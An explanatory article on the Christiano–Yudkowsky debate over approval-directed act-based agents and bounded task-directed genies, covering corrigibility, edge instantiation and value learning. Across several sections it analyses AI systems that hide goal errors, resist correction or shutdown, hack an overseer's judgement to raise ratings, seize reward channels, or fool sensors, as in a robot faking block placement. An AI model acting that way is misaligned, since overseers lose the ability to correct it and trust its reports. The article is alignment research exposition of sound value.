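# Act-based agents versus task-directed genies: the Christiano–Yudkowsky debate of 2015 and 2016

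## What were Christiano and Yudkowsky arguing about?

In 2015 and 2016, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which kind of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) people should try to build first. Christiano proposed *act-based agents*, which have no long-term goals of their own and choose each action according to their users' short-term preferences about that action. Yudkowsky proposed a *task-directed AGI*, or *genie*, which carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and effort, and stops when it has finished. They argued mostly in blog posts and in comment threads on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky wrote much of the site's material on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

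By then Yudkowsky had spent well over a decade on that problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded; MIRI's *New paper* (2014) lists him on its research team. Christiano was still a graduate student. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of accident risks that he co-wrote, lists his affiliation as UC Berkeley. According to Filan (2021), he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and later joined the Alignment Research Center. His background in learning theory may explain why he kept trying to restate safety problems as learning problems.

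### The fear they shared

In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, Christiano made one of his main objections to goal-directed AI: a system with a misspecified goal would actively oppose its users and have a motive to conceal the error. Even if a capable AI's goal is only slightly wrong, changing it would leave the AI's current goal unmet. The AI therefore does better by its current goal if it hides the mistake or stops its users from correcting it.

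Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Edge instantiation* that a slightly wrong goal usually leads to an outcome that is more than slightly wrong. The term refers to the tendency of strong optimization to find extreme solutions that satisfy the stated objective but violate its intent. His example goes back to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile and training that goal on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of smiles but doesn't constrain their size, so the AI would get the most smiles by making each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the same point more generally, saying that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme.

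Optimization makes ambiguity a worse problem. An AI that picked at random among all the things that count as a smile might surprise you, but it wouldn't systematically tend toward the strangest one. An optimizer does, even after you patch the objective. If you forbid the tiny faces, the new maximum is probably some other extreme case that you didn't think of.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the vocabulary for the debate in *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AIs into "castes". An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. Katja Grace summarized Bostrom's chapter on these castes for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014).

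Bostrom doubted that the castes differ as much as their names suggest. He thought the line between a genie and a sovereign was fine, since either could, for example, describe what it was about to do before doing it. He also thought each caste could roughly emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them but hardly in what they could ultimately do. Nor did he think it was obvious which castes are safer. A genie's safety depends on whoever commands it, who may be a single person, and an agent with domesticated goals is still a powerful agent whose goals don't match ours.

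Grace added that the preview helps only if the genie knows enough about your values to point out the feature of its plan that would bother you, but is unsure whether you would mind. A genie that is wrong about your values, and doesn't know where, can describe its plan at length without mentioning the part that matters. This seems right, and it means that a human in the loop is not much of a safety measure by itself.

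Yudkowsky's definition of a genie is stricter than Bostrom's. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he required that a bounded amount of effort be enough to carry out each order, and that the AI not rank the finished state higher and higher as it puts in more work. A genie told to make as much steel as it can would still be a genie under Bostrom's definition, since it took a command, but it would behave much like a sovereign whose goal was to make steel. Yudkowsky's definition rules out the order itself. This partly answers Bostrom's doubt about the fine line between genies and sovereigns, provided somebody can work out how to build an AI that treats a job as finished.

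### Why neither man wanted to start with a sovereign

A sovereign acts on its own judgement about the long run, so it needs a correct account of everything people value. Yudkowsky usually pictured a friendly sovereign as an AI running *coherent extrapolated volition*, which roughly means doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He suspected that this was impossibly hard in practice, and wrote that building a genie instead might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other damage is also difficult, but it may be a good deal easier than telling it everything that matters. A genie can also check with its user before and during the job, and its makers can limit its abilities to what the job needs.

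In the comments, he gave a more than 50 percent chance that building a sovereign, and knowing that you have built one, is much harder than building a genie. He also gave some probability to a gloomier case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything you specify at all, and a sovereign is only 1 percent harder than a genie. He also wanted people to *think* about sovereigns first, because doing so reveals problems that someone thinking only about genies would skip.

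Christiano's reason had more to do with commitment. If you build a goal-directed AI, you may lock in its way of making decisions, its starting assumptions about the world, and its attitude toward infinite quantities, along with its goal. The AI may never correct an error in any of these by itself. An agent that does what its users approve of commits them to very little, since they needn't settle a question until it comes up, and they can approve of changes to the agent's design.

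Yudkowsky's page on edge instantiation lists several ways to avoid the problem. You could build an AI that cares about everything people care about, which leaves no free variable to be pushed to an extreme. You could build one that pursues a goal well enough and then stops (*mild optimization*), or one that does its job while changing as little else as possible (*low impact*). Or you could find some other way out. A sovereign needs the first option, while a genie would rely on mild optimization and low impact. Christiano's agents belong in the last category, and much of the later debate was about whether they avoid edge instantiation at all.

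A genie restrained enough to trust might also be too weak to matter, so Yudkowsky judged limited designs by whether they could perform a *pivotal act*, a single achievement large enough to improve humanity's prospects with AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of a genie that builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its operators use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 190 years to work on alignment in a week of outside time. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, wouldn't count, because the alignment problem would remain. Until about 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes.

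On Arbital, Christiano described people and AI systems growing more capable together, rather than a single decisive act. The AI would help people do whatever they were trying to do at the time. He meant this arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then. By that point, he expected all thinking about AI from the time of the debate to be obsolete.

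Both plans need some way to correct mistakes. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let people correct, redirect or shut it down, and to help them do so. The standard example is a shutdown button. A corrigible AI shuts down when its programmers press the button, and so do any machines it has built. It doesn't disable the button beforehand or trick anyone into pressing it. When MIRI announced its paper on the subject in October 2014, it reported that no proposal it had examined met all of these demands. Hudson (2025) still found no published specification of a goal that was both corrigible and *competitive*, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternatives, and offered a construction to fill the gap.

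### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's Arbital article *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, first posted in October 2015, draws the distinction that best shows how the two designs relate. He wrote that people who say an AI should "learn what I want" may mean either of two quite different things, with a spectrum between them.

On the *ambitious* reading, the AI learns your preferences about the very long run. It could keep pursuing your goals after you died, and it might do things this month that you would never have thought of doing, because it has worked out that they serve what you really want. On the *narrow* reading, the AI learns the subgoals you are pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug in a program without adding new ones. It helps with those, perhaps correcting errors you would recognize as errors,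 but doesn't try to replace your subgoals with better ones.

The ambitious version requires answers that people don't have, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's and which kinds of creatures matter. People give inconsistent answers even to much simpler questions, and Christiano thought it was unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. He suspected that in many cases there is no unified fact about "what I want" for the AI to find.

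Christiano himself raised an obvious weakness of the narrow version. A clever enough machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and sooner or later people will want those plans. He replied that narrow preferences cover more than they seem to. "Stay in control of the AI systems I use", "acquire resources" and "understand the world better" are all things people want now, and an AI could pursue them with all its ingenuity. An AI that understands people's short-term aims could also help them avoid mistakes while they think about their long-term ones, and people working with AI assistants might form very sophisticated plans themselves. He expected good narrow learning to make the control problem much simpler, but admitted that nobody yet understood the relationship between the two very well.

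The boundary of "narrow" is also unclear. Christiano gave the example of a machine choosing a chess move. You might have preferences about the move (castling looks best), what it leads to (you'd rather keep the bishop), the result of the game, the respect your research team earns by winning, and living a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before, and he could not say at which step a small error in learning the preference becomes dangerous.

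Both designs are at the narrow end of this range. Yudkowsky explicitly placed genies there on his page, and Christiano defined act-based agents by their concern with users' short-term preferences. In the comments, Christiano remarked that the genie, as Yudkowsky then described it, seemed to include all act-based agents. Yudkowsky disagreed. People give his genie its short-term goals, and it carries them out without working out why they chose them. An act-based agent, as he understood it, predicts which short-term steps people would approve of, so it needs some model of how people connect those steps to the future they hope for.

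### The order of events

In late 2014, Christiano published his proposal for an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects its human overseer to rate highest after thinking it over. About a year later, he revisited the proposal's advantages and problems in *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital. By then he had also written about imitating users and about narrow value learning, and he called all three approaches "act-based", a term he credited to Yudkowsky. The long exchange beneath Yudkowsky's page on genies dates from around December 2015.

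On 15 March 2016, Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* listed what a genie would need if asked to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. He revised the list until 14 April, and Christiano responded to it in the comments. In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote up the reasoning on each side of a broader dispute over whether anyone could align the "messy" AI that machine learning produces.

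### Where they disagreed

Much of the exchange concerns whether learning from human approval is enough to keep a task bounded. Christiano wanted the system to learn nearly every item on Yudkowsky's list. People would reject plans with huge side effects, for example, and the agent would learn to avoid those effects. Yudkowsky expected some of this learning to go wrong in a powerful system, and wanted researchers to understand restraint well enough to design it in. Christiano called this an empirical question in the Arbital thread. Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might not arrive until a mistake would be fatal. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

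The two designs also relied on their operators in different ways. A genie's users choose its tasks, and Yudkowsky listed the ongoing temptation this creates for them as the design's obvious disadvantage. Christiano's agents have only as much foresight as their users, so for the agents to act wisely, the users must be wise and roughly keep up with the machines intellectually, with help from other AI systems.

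They also disagreed about which design could compete. Christiano thought that a genie that has to consult a person on every medium- or long-term decision would soon be hopelessly slow next to an act-based agent, which predicts what the person would say. Yudkowsky saw no computational disadvantage in a genie, but he was comparing it with a sovereign, so for some time they were answering different questions.

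## How does an act-based agent choose its actions?

The three designs that Christiano called act-based differ in what they predict about the user. An approval-directed agent predicts the rating its overseer would give each action. An imitation learner predicts what the user would do, or would tell it to do, and does that. A narrow value learner works out the user's current aims and takes the action that best serves them.

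Imitation is the most ordinary of these. Few researchers say they work on it, but Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that it is a dominant way of training machines. For example, a system that recognizes objects in photographs copies the people who labelled its training photographs, and a translation system copies human translators.

### Arranging a meeting for Tuesday

In the Tuesday appointment example from Christiano's Arbital article on value learning, you want to meet a colleague and would normally email her to ask when she is free.

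An imitation learner sends the email that you would have sent. If you usually forget that the recipient works in another time zone, it proposes the wrong hour too.

Suppose you ask an approval-directed agent to arrange a meeting with a colleague. The agent considers various messages and bookings, and predicts how you would rate each one if you thought it over carefully. It may find that your colleague shares her calendar, and that you would rate booking a free hour above sending an email, even though you would never have thought to check her calendar. It gets the time zone right as long as you would notice a mistake on reflection.

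A narrow value learner has inferred from your behavior that you want a meeting on Tuesday and dislike inconveniencing people. It looks for actions that serve those two aims, rather than predicting a rating. It might propose the half hour after a meeting that the other person is already attending in your building. It won't decide that you need a different career and apply for jobs on your behalf, which an ambitious value learner conceivably might.

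On a task this easy, all three probably arrange much the same meeting. Christiano worked out the approval-directed version in the most detail.

### The approval rule

In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, Christiano wrote V(a) for the extent to which the overseer would consider an action *a* to be a good one, upon reflection. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a V(a)$$

which is just the action with the highest value of V. The agent usually can't be sure what the overseer would conclude, so in practice it takes the action with the highest *expected* rating.

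If programmers had a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, they could implement the rule almost word for word. For each available action, the agent would ask the system how the overseer would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The agent would then take the action with the highest expected rating.

This rule doesn't produce the best possible decisions. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer would *think* are good, which aren't always the moves that are actually good. If the overseer can't see the point of a brilliant sacrifice, even after thinking it over, the agent won't play it. A weak agent may also fail to find a good move, or fail to predict that the overseer would like it. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

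In his original Arbital post, Christiano explains why the overseer wouldn't simply do the job himself. The ratings are hypothetical, so the overseer can be doing something else while any number of agents predict what he would say. An agent can also predict the verdict of a much better-equipped overseer, who thinks about each decision for longer than would be practical in real life and has powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

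The overseer can also rate much smaller steps. A chess program makes many choices about which lines of play to explore before it makes a move. If the agent makes each of these choices the way the overseer would advise after careful thought, it can play much better than the overseer. Someone who couldn't find a winning combination may still judge well whether a particular line deserves another look.

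Finally, the agents can help improve the overseer. One agent might advise him while he rates another, or might itself oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano's plan was to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both together. He expected this process to lead to a good result, provided that the early overseers approve of the scaling and can recognize a real improvement. The second condition is hard to meet, because an early overseer who mistakes a more persuasive successor for a wiser one passes the mistake on to every later overseer.

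### How to rate a risky bridge

The rule doesn't specify how the overseer should assign ratings, and an obvious way of doing so can go badly wrong. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. The agent thinks the bridge is 99 percent likely to be sound, in which case driving is the best action. Otherwise, waiting is best. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for waiting, so the agent drives, accepting a 1 percent chance of disaster to avoid a delay.

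The trouble is that this scale has no room for *how much* worse one action is than another. An unnecessary wait and a plunge into the river both get a 0. So let the overseer give ratings that reflect the outcomes: 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, and 0.995 for waiting. Driving now has an expected rating of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

and waiting wins with 0.995. On these ratings a collapse is 200 times as bad as a needless wait, so the agent will cross only if it puts the risk below 0.5 percent.

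The overseer could instead judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, and rate crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought the overseer should probably do both. Either way, it helps if the overseer understands what the agent was thinking, including which possibilities it considered.

None of this would matter if the agent could predict the ratings exactly, because it would then do what the overseer would have told it to do. The scale between 0 and 1 handles the agent's uncertainty. An overseer who ignores that uncertainty can give accurate verdicts and still end up with an agent that drives recklessly.

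### Why judge actions and not outcomes?

Christiano's main objection to building an agent that brings about the future its overseer rates highest is that judging a future takes far more knowledge than judging an action. Judging an action requires only as much knowledge as the agent has. A future may span billions of years and include societies as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers, and anyone evaluating it would first have to settle the questions that make ambitious value learning so hard.

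He illustrated this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which one. But for the agent to choose well, they only need to work out which box is *more likely* to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think.

Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence would favor A, so the agent takes A. An overseer with better evidence might know for certain that the diamond is in B, but the agent can't predict that. It can only estimate a 70 percent chance that a fully informed overseer would choose A, so it still takes A. But an overseer who knows less than the agent may favor B for reasons the agent can see are mistaken, and the agent will then take B anyway.

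(The overseer at the bridge also knew more than the agent did, and there it caused trouble. The difference is in the stakes. Picking the wrong box costs the same whichever box it is, so a scale of 0 and 1 loses nothing.)

This modest standard also has a practical benefit. People can't reflect enough to judge a whole future, but they can think through a single action with the help of AI assistants. Their verdicts can then serve as training data for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answers. Christiano thought this turned his proposal from something very speculative into something people could build at the time. But it also replaces a hypothetical overseer who has unlimited patience with a real one who has perhaps a week. He called it a big open question whether such a person could understand everything the agent understands. The diamond argument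 works only if the overseer knows at least as much as the agent, and this gets harder to guarantee as the agent improves.

### Learning from examples without seeking reward

Christiano was less comfortable with agents that learn the meaning of "approval" purely from examples. In his version, the agent keeps a model of what it will observe and how much approval each action would get at each time step. At step T it takes the action with the highest expected approval for that step, then records what its sensors show. The overseer can go back at any time and rate any action at any step, including actions the agent didn't take, and the agent updates its model.

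This looks a lot like an agent that seeks reward. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that chooses whatever will bring it the most reward. If the reward comes from a person at a keyboard, AIXI has a motive to take over the keyboard. But Christiano wrote that his agent would make no effort to manipulate the overseer's judgements. A commenter objected that it was just AIXI with a horizon of one step, and would surely trick the overseer if it could do so in a single action.

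Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating both by being what the overseer rates and by changing the overseer. A reward-seeking agent considers both effects, but his approval-directed agent considers only the first. Suppose action X makes the overseer raise all his ratings by 0.2, and he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. The reward-seeking agent chooses X because it ends up with 0.1 more reward. The approval-directed agent chooses Y because the overseer rates Y higher than X whether or not his ratings have been raised.

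So the two kinds of agent do differ. The protection has a hole in it, however, which Christiano described himself. Imagine that the agent can either do nothing or hack the overseer's mind. The normal overseer would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and hacking at 0. After a hack, he would rate hacking at 1 and doing nothing at 0. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A reward-seeker compares 0.9 with 1, and hacks. The approval-directed agent first estimates the probability *p* that the ratings will come from a hacked overseer, and then compares

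$$0.9\,(1-p) \quad \text{for doing nothing with} \quad p \quad \text{for hacking.}$$

Hacking scores higher than behaving if *p* is more than about 0.47, but *p* depends on what the agent itself is going to do. Whichever of the two the agent expects to do will score higher, so its expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano thought it was hard to know which would happen in practice.

Christiano relied more on two other safeguards. Designers can make each action too small to contain an entire takeover, and the overseer can rate an action as though it had not happened. The first safeguard depends on what counts as one action. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice pointed out that Christiano sometimes counted something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action, which is large enough to contain a plan. Christiano wouldn't have used the learning-from-examples design where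 the stakes were high.

### What if the agent can't copy a person?

An imitation learner gains nothing from fooling its overseer, unless the overseer would take the same action. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano therefore suggested using approval for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and imitation for very powerful ones, which can copy a person well. But real systems tend to have uneven abilities, so a system might be persuasive enough to manipulate its user and still be unable to do much of what the user does.

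It is hard to say how such a system would behave if you trained it to imitate. Christiano explained in *Against mimicry* that the outcome depends on how the system approximates an objective it can't meet. One could have a person score how closely each action resembles the intended behavior and train the system to maximize the score. He thought some return to maximization like this was sensible, and that it was the only response anyone really understood. But it brings back the problems that imitation was supposed to avoid.

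His alternative was to have the human make the copying easier. In this game, a human overseer and the agent both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document, and a second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell which of them produced which document. The agent tries to pass for the human, and the human tries to pass for the agent while always completing the task properly. The human therefore looks for a way to write the document that the agent could also manage.

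The evaluator must be able to tell success at the task from failure. The human always succeeds, so once the evaluator can no longer tell the two players apart, the agent must be succeeding too. Christiano adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to spot it. The real data in those networks is fixed, whereas the human in Christiano's game changes their behavior to resemble the agent's.

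This approach is appealing because the agent never optimizes for any effect on the world. It only tries to look human to the evaluator, and causing a catastrophe would be strong evidence that it was not human. After training, the agent would act by itself most of the time, with an occasional round of the game to check it and keep it learning.

The drawback is that the agent can do less. It can accomplish a task only in a way that both players can manage, so it can be less capable than either of them. Christiano gave the example of a human who can move only by walking and a machine that can move only by crawling. Their "intersection" can't move at all, even though each of them can. So the agent would again need successively stronger overseers, and Christiano was less sure that this would work here than in the approval-directed case.

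### Do goals come back inside the agent?

Even an agent that just predicts ratings has to decide how to predict them. It might perform a calculation *because* the result will help it predict the overseer, and that is goal-directed reasoning. The problem gets worse as the predictions get harder. To predict somebody's answer to a difficult mathematical question, a system may have to break the question into parts and work out which parts are worth pursuing. A system doing this is planning about as competently as the person. Christiano largely accepted this argument.

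His solution was to apply the approval rule again, inside the agent. The agent would perform a calculation because the overseer would rate that calculation highly. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he compared two standards for these internal choices. Under the first, the agent makes every internal choice to maximize V(a) for the action it finally takes. Under the second, each internal choice *i* has its own approval function, Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that choice. He preferred the second wherever people could make it work.

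The preference makes sense because the overseer will sometimes give a high rating to an action that he has misunderstood. An agent whose internal processes all aim at a high final rating has reason to look for such actions. An agent that follows the second standard would first have to search for the overseer's errors, and the overseer would presumably give that part of its reasoning a low rating.

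An act-based agent can't choose every internal step by working out whether its overseer would approve, because working that out involves internal steps too, such as moving numbers around in memory. At some level the agent just runs its code. Christiano replied that the same is true of goal-directed systems, whose lowest-level steps also happen because a programmer put them there. He also thought that small approval-directed parts were sometimes the easier kind to build. For example, he had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could equally have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict what he would say.

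He wasn't very worried even if the first standard turned out to be the only feasible one. Flawed goal-directed reasoning inside the agent would have to cause irreversible harm while the agent was choosing a single action, and V would give harmful actions a low score. The best counterexample he could think of, which he didn't take very seriously, was extortion, in which an outsider somehow threatens the part of the agent that manages its memory and makes it forget a crucial fact.

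This reply seems weaker than the rest of his case. V is the overseer's considered judgement, but the agent has only a prediction of V, produced by the same reasoning that is under suspicion. If that reasoning has gone wrong, it can't be relied on to give harmful actions low scores. IssaRice listed a similar doubt, that if the best way to predict the overseer involves creating goal-seeking processes inside the agent, those processes may eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

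Christiano called this probably the most important question for further work, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In the original post, he doubted that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by blindly searching through possible programs and keeping those that behaved well, because a program that gets high approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He later came to think that a powerful search of this kind, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce such an agent.

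Researchers still disagree about this. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the imitation learner against six arguments that it could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the system. Their conclusion covers only imitation, so an agent that searches for the highest-rated action would need a separate defense.

### What are "short-term preferences"?

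Your first reaction to an action, which is roughly what you would say if asked now, may differ from what you would think of it after a long discussion. Christiano called the first a *preference-as-elicited* and the second a *preference-on-reflection*. When he wrote that act-based agents follow short-term preferences, he meant preferences on reflection. They are "short-term" because they are about what should happen next, not because you formed them quickly.

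A commenter illustrated the difference between long-term and short-term preferences with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference as elicited is the move that its neural network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations. Christiano added that with perfect reflection, the program would rank each move by its true chance of leading to a win.

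So a short-term preference can reflect a lot about the long term. Another participant worried that the agent would feed people junk food, since they enjoy the taste now and the harm comes later. But people rank what happens next partly by what it leads to, and Christiano intended short-term preferences to include those considerations.

Christiano had a good reason not to settle for elicited preferences. Most people would want an AI to keep them in control and well informed, but users may be unable to tell whether they are in control. An agent that aimed only to give them the impression of control at that moment could do so with a reassuring display.

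It is less clear how much reflection to allow. In 2014 Christiano suggested a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. Someone who thinks for a very long time might change his priorities or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano later acknowledged that no process of reflection is certain to capture what a person really wants. It might, for example, leave him selfish and opposed to the values he started with.

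The word "narrow" caused further confusion. In the post that introduced the term "act-based", Christiano used "narrow" for preferences about the next step, as if it meant "short-term". Some readers concluded that an act-based agent would only do things whose rationale its user could understand. Christiano later said that he had only used "narrow" to describe a kind of value learning. When a reader quoted the old post, he conceded that he had used the word differently there, and apologized. The researcher Wei Dai then noted in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* that short-term preferences and narrow preferences are different. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's later plan for training increasingly capable AIs with the help of earlier ones.) Dai also understood "act-based" to have changed meaning. He thought it once suggested a simple AI that does the sort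 of thing a human would do, but that most people now use it for any AI designed to satisfy short-term preferences on reflection.

This affects what happens when somebody presses the off switch. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that if the user decides to reward shutting down, the agent shuts down, with reasonable exceptions for extreme cases. But an agent that follows preferences on reflection might predict that you would, after more thought, want it to keep running. Dai's list notes that such an agent may resist correction even though it knows you currently want it to accept correction. It may have extrapolated your views badly, or your considered view may really be different. Christiano agreed that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people's considered preferences favor corrigibility, and suggested that designers might want to enforce it anyway for robustness. That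 is a concession to Yudkowsky's side, since somebody would have to design that restraint.

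## How is a task-directed genie meant to finish a job and stop?

An act-based agent stops when it predicts that its overseer would want it to. A genie doesn't rely on that prediction, so its makers need to give it orders it can finish and ensure that it treats a finished order as finished. Yudkowsky called such an order a *task*, which he defined in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

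"Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task in this sense, but "paint all cars on Earth pink" looks like one. The number of cars is limited, they are all on one planet, and the job is over once they are pink.

But a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded effort. Yudkowsky's example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its *expected* score, it maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full enough. Even after a few buckets have filled the cauldron, that probability is slightly below 1, because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory wrong. Another bucket makes success very slightly more likely, and the score doesn't penalize pouring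 it. An AI that painted cars on this principle would keep repainting them and digging for buried ones for as long as it could.

Suppose the broomstick instead accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron. It can find such a plan, carry it out and stop. Yudkowsky thought this finally qualified as a task but still wasn't safe. Flooding the workshop also meets the 95 percent requirement, and the rule doesn't restrict what the broomstick does after one o'clock. The AI's internal processes need limits too, because a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible has an endless job.

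### Why start with tasks?

Yudkowsky preferred a genie to a sovereign because a genie can consult its user, its jobs end, and it needs only enough power and enough understanding of human values for the job at hand. He acknowledged on Arbital that these advantages have conditions. For example, a genie will ask about an ambiguity only if it notices the ambiguity.

Limiting the AI's power is also hard. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky described the aim as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than ensuring that it returns the right answer. But extra power helps with almost any job, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire it in many places. They also can't simply turn down one ability, because a general intelligence doesn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes. If it can invent a new paint, it may well be able to invent a poison. Yudkowsky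 thought that people who suggested leaving out "drive" or "emotion" were picturing a different kind of machine.

If researchers thought about sovereigns first, as he advised, they could list every problem a sovereign raises and then check whether a particular genie design makes each one any easier.

### Just paint the cars

Much of the difficulty with a harmless-sounding order like "paint all cars pink" is getting the genie to do just that and nothing more, a condition the order leaves unstated. The table pairs some of the failures that worried Yudkowsky and his colleagues with the safeguard most relevant to each.

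| What the AI might do | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Make its own camera image pink, or paint cars white and shine pink light on them | Task identification |
| Learn the wrong idea from examples that fit several ideas | Flagging ambiguous concepts |
| Make tiny pink objects that technically count as cars, or use a cheap poisonous paint | Conservative concepts |
| Use self-replicating painting machines that spread after the job is done | Low impact |
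| Paint everything on Earth, to be sure of missing no car | Mild optimization |
| Develop new technology or take over new resources without permission | Querying the user |
| Switch itself off on command, but leave its machines running | An abort button |

The pairing is loose. For instance, conservative planning would also discourage self-replicating machines. Yudkowsky wanted the safeguards to overlap so that a flaw in one needn't be fatal.

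### What counts as a pink car?

In *Task identification problem*, Yudkowsky treated this mainly as a problem of communication. The AI has to learn which job comes next and which outcomes count as doing it. If you hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell the AI to "do this", it receives only a grid of pixels. It might conclude that you want more pink pixels, or that it should get you to hold up more pictures.

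In a comment under Yudkowsky's list, Christiano passed on a real example from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. As he remembered it, her team had shown a robot how to put a block in a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to produce whatever it recognized as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were in the slot. Christiano thought the team had fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

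Extra sensors are a good fix for a robot arm. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that adding sensors probably wouldn't work for a very capable AI, which might fool them all at once. They imagined training an AI to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The AI could put a printed photograph in front of the camera, place a rock on the scale and trick the person.

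They suggested starting from a state of the world G in which there is certainly a sandwich, and rewarding the AI for reaching a state S that resembles it:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(S) is a short list of features that summarizes the state. The AI would choose features that help to predict what it will observe later. For example, a photograph of a sandwich looks like a real sandwich until the camera moves, and a white car under a pink lamp looks pink until somebody drives it into daylight.

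The proposal has a problem if the AI connects its sensors to a simulation, because every later observation will also look right. Taylor and colleagues thought it might help to require features that change slowly. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it could still see that there is no sandwich, so that moment is far from the goal. If the features can't change suddenly, the next moment must be far from the goal too. They considered this worth exploring, but hadn't tested it.

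Even with perfect sensors, the training examples may fit several concepts. Arbital gives the old story of a neural network that was trained to find tanks in a forest but learned to recognize sunny days, because all the tank photographs were taken on sunny days. Taylor and colleagues repeat a version in which the network was telling Soviet tanks from American ones, and since the details vary, the story may well be folklore. They also heard a similar story from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich about his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to identify bugs on microscope slides with great accuracy by looking at the size of the bubbles, which depended on the day someone made the slide.

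Yudkowsky wanted the AI to notice that "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all fit its training pictures, and to ask which one the user meant. This differs from the usual practice of asking about borderline cases, in which an AI that had already settled on brightness would show the user meaningless images of medium brightness. The user would say they contained no tanks, and the AI would conclude that a tank requires a *very* bright picture. Christiano replied on Arbital that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably work out what was going on. He thought it would be harder to make it want to ask.

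### Conservative concepts

An AI won't notice every ambiguity, so Yudkowsky also wanted it to stay close to its examples. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, you tell the AI that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simple rule "odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which has 954 digits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits equally well and admits only five numbers that you didn't mention, while "primes between 3 and 19" admits only three.

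The narrowest rule would admit only 3, 5, 13 and 19. That rule is neither simple nor useful, because an AI that learned what a car is this way would recognize only the cars in its examples. A *conservative concept* has a simple boundary that admits as few new cases as possible.

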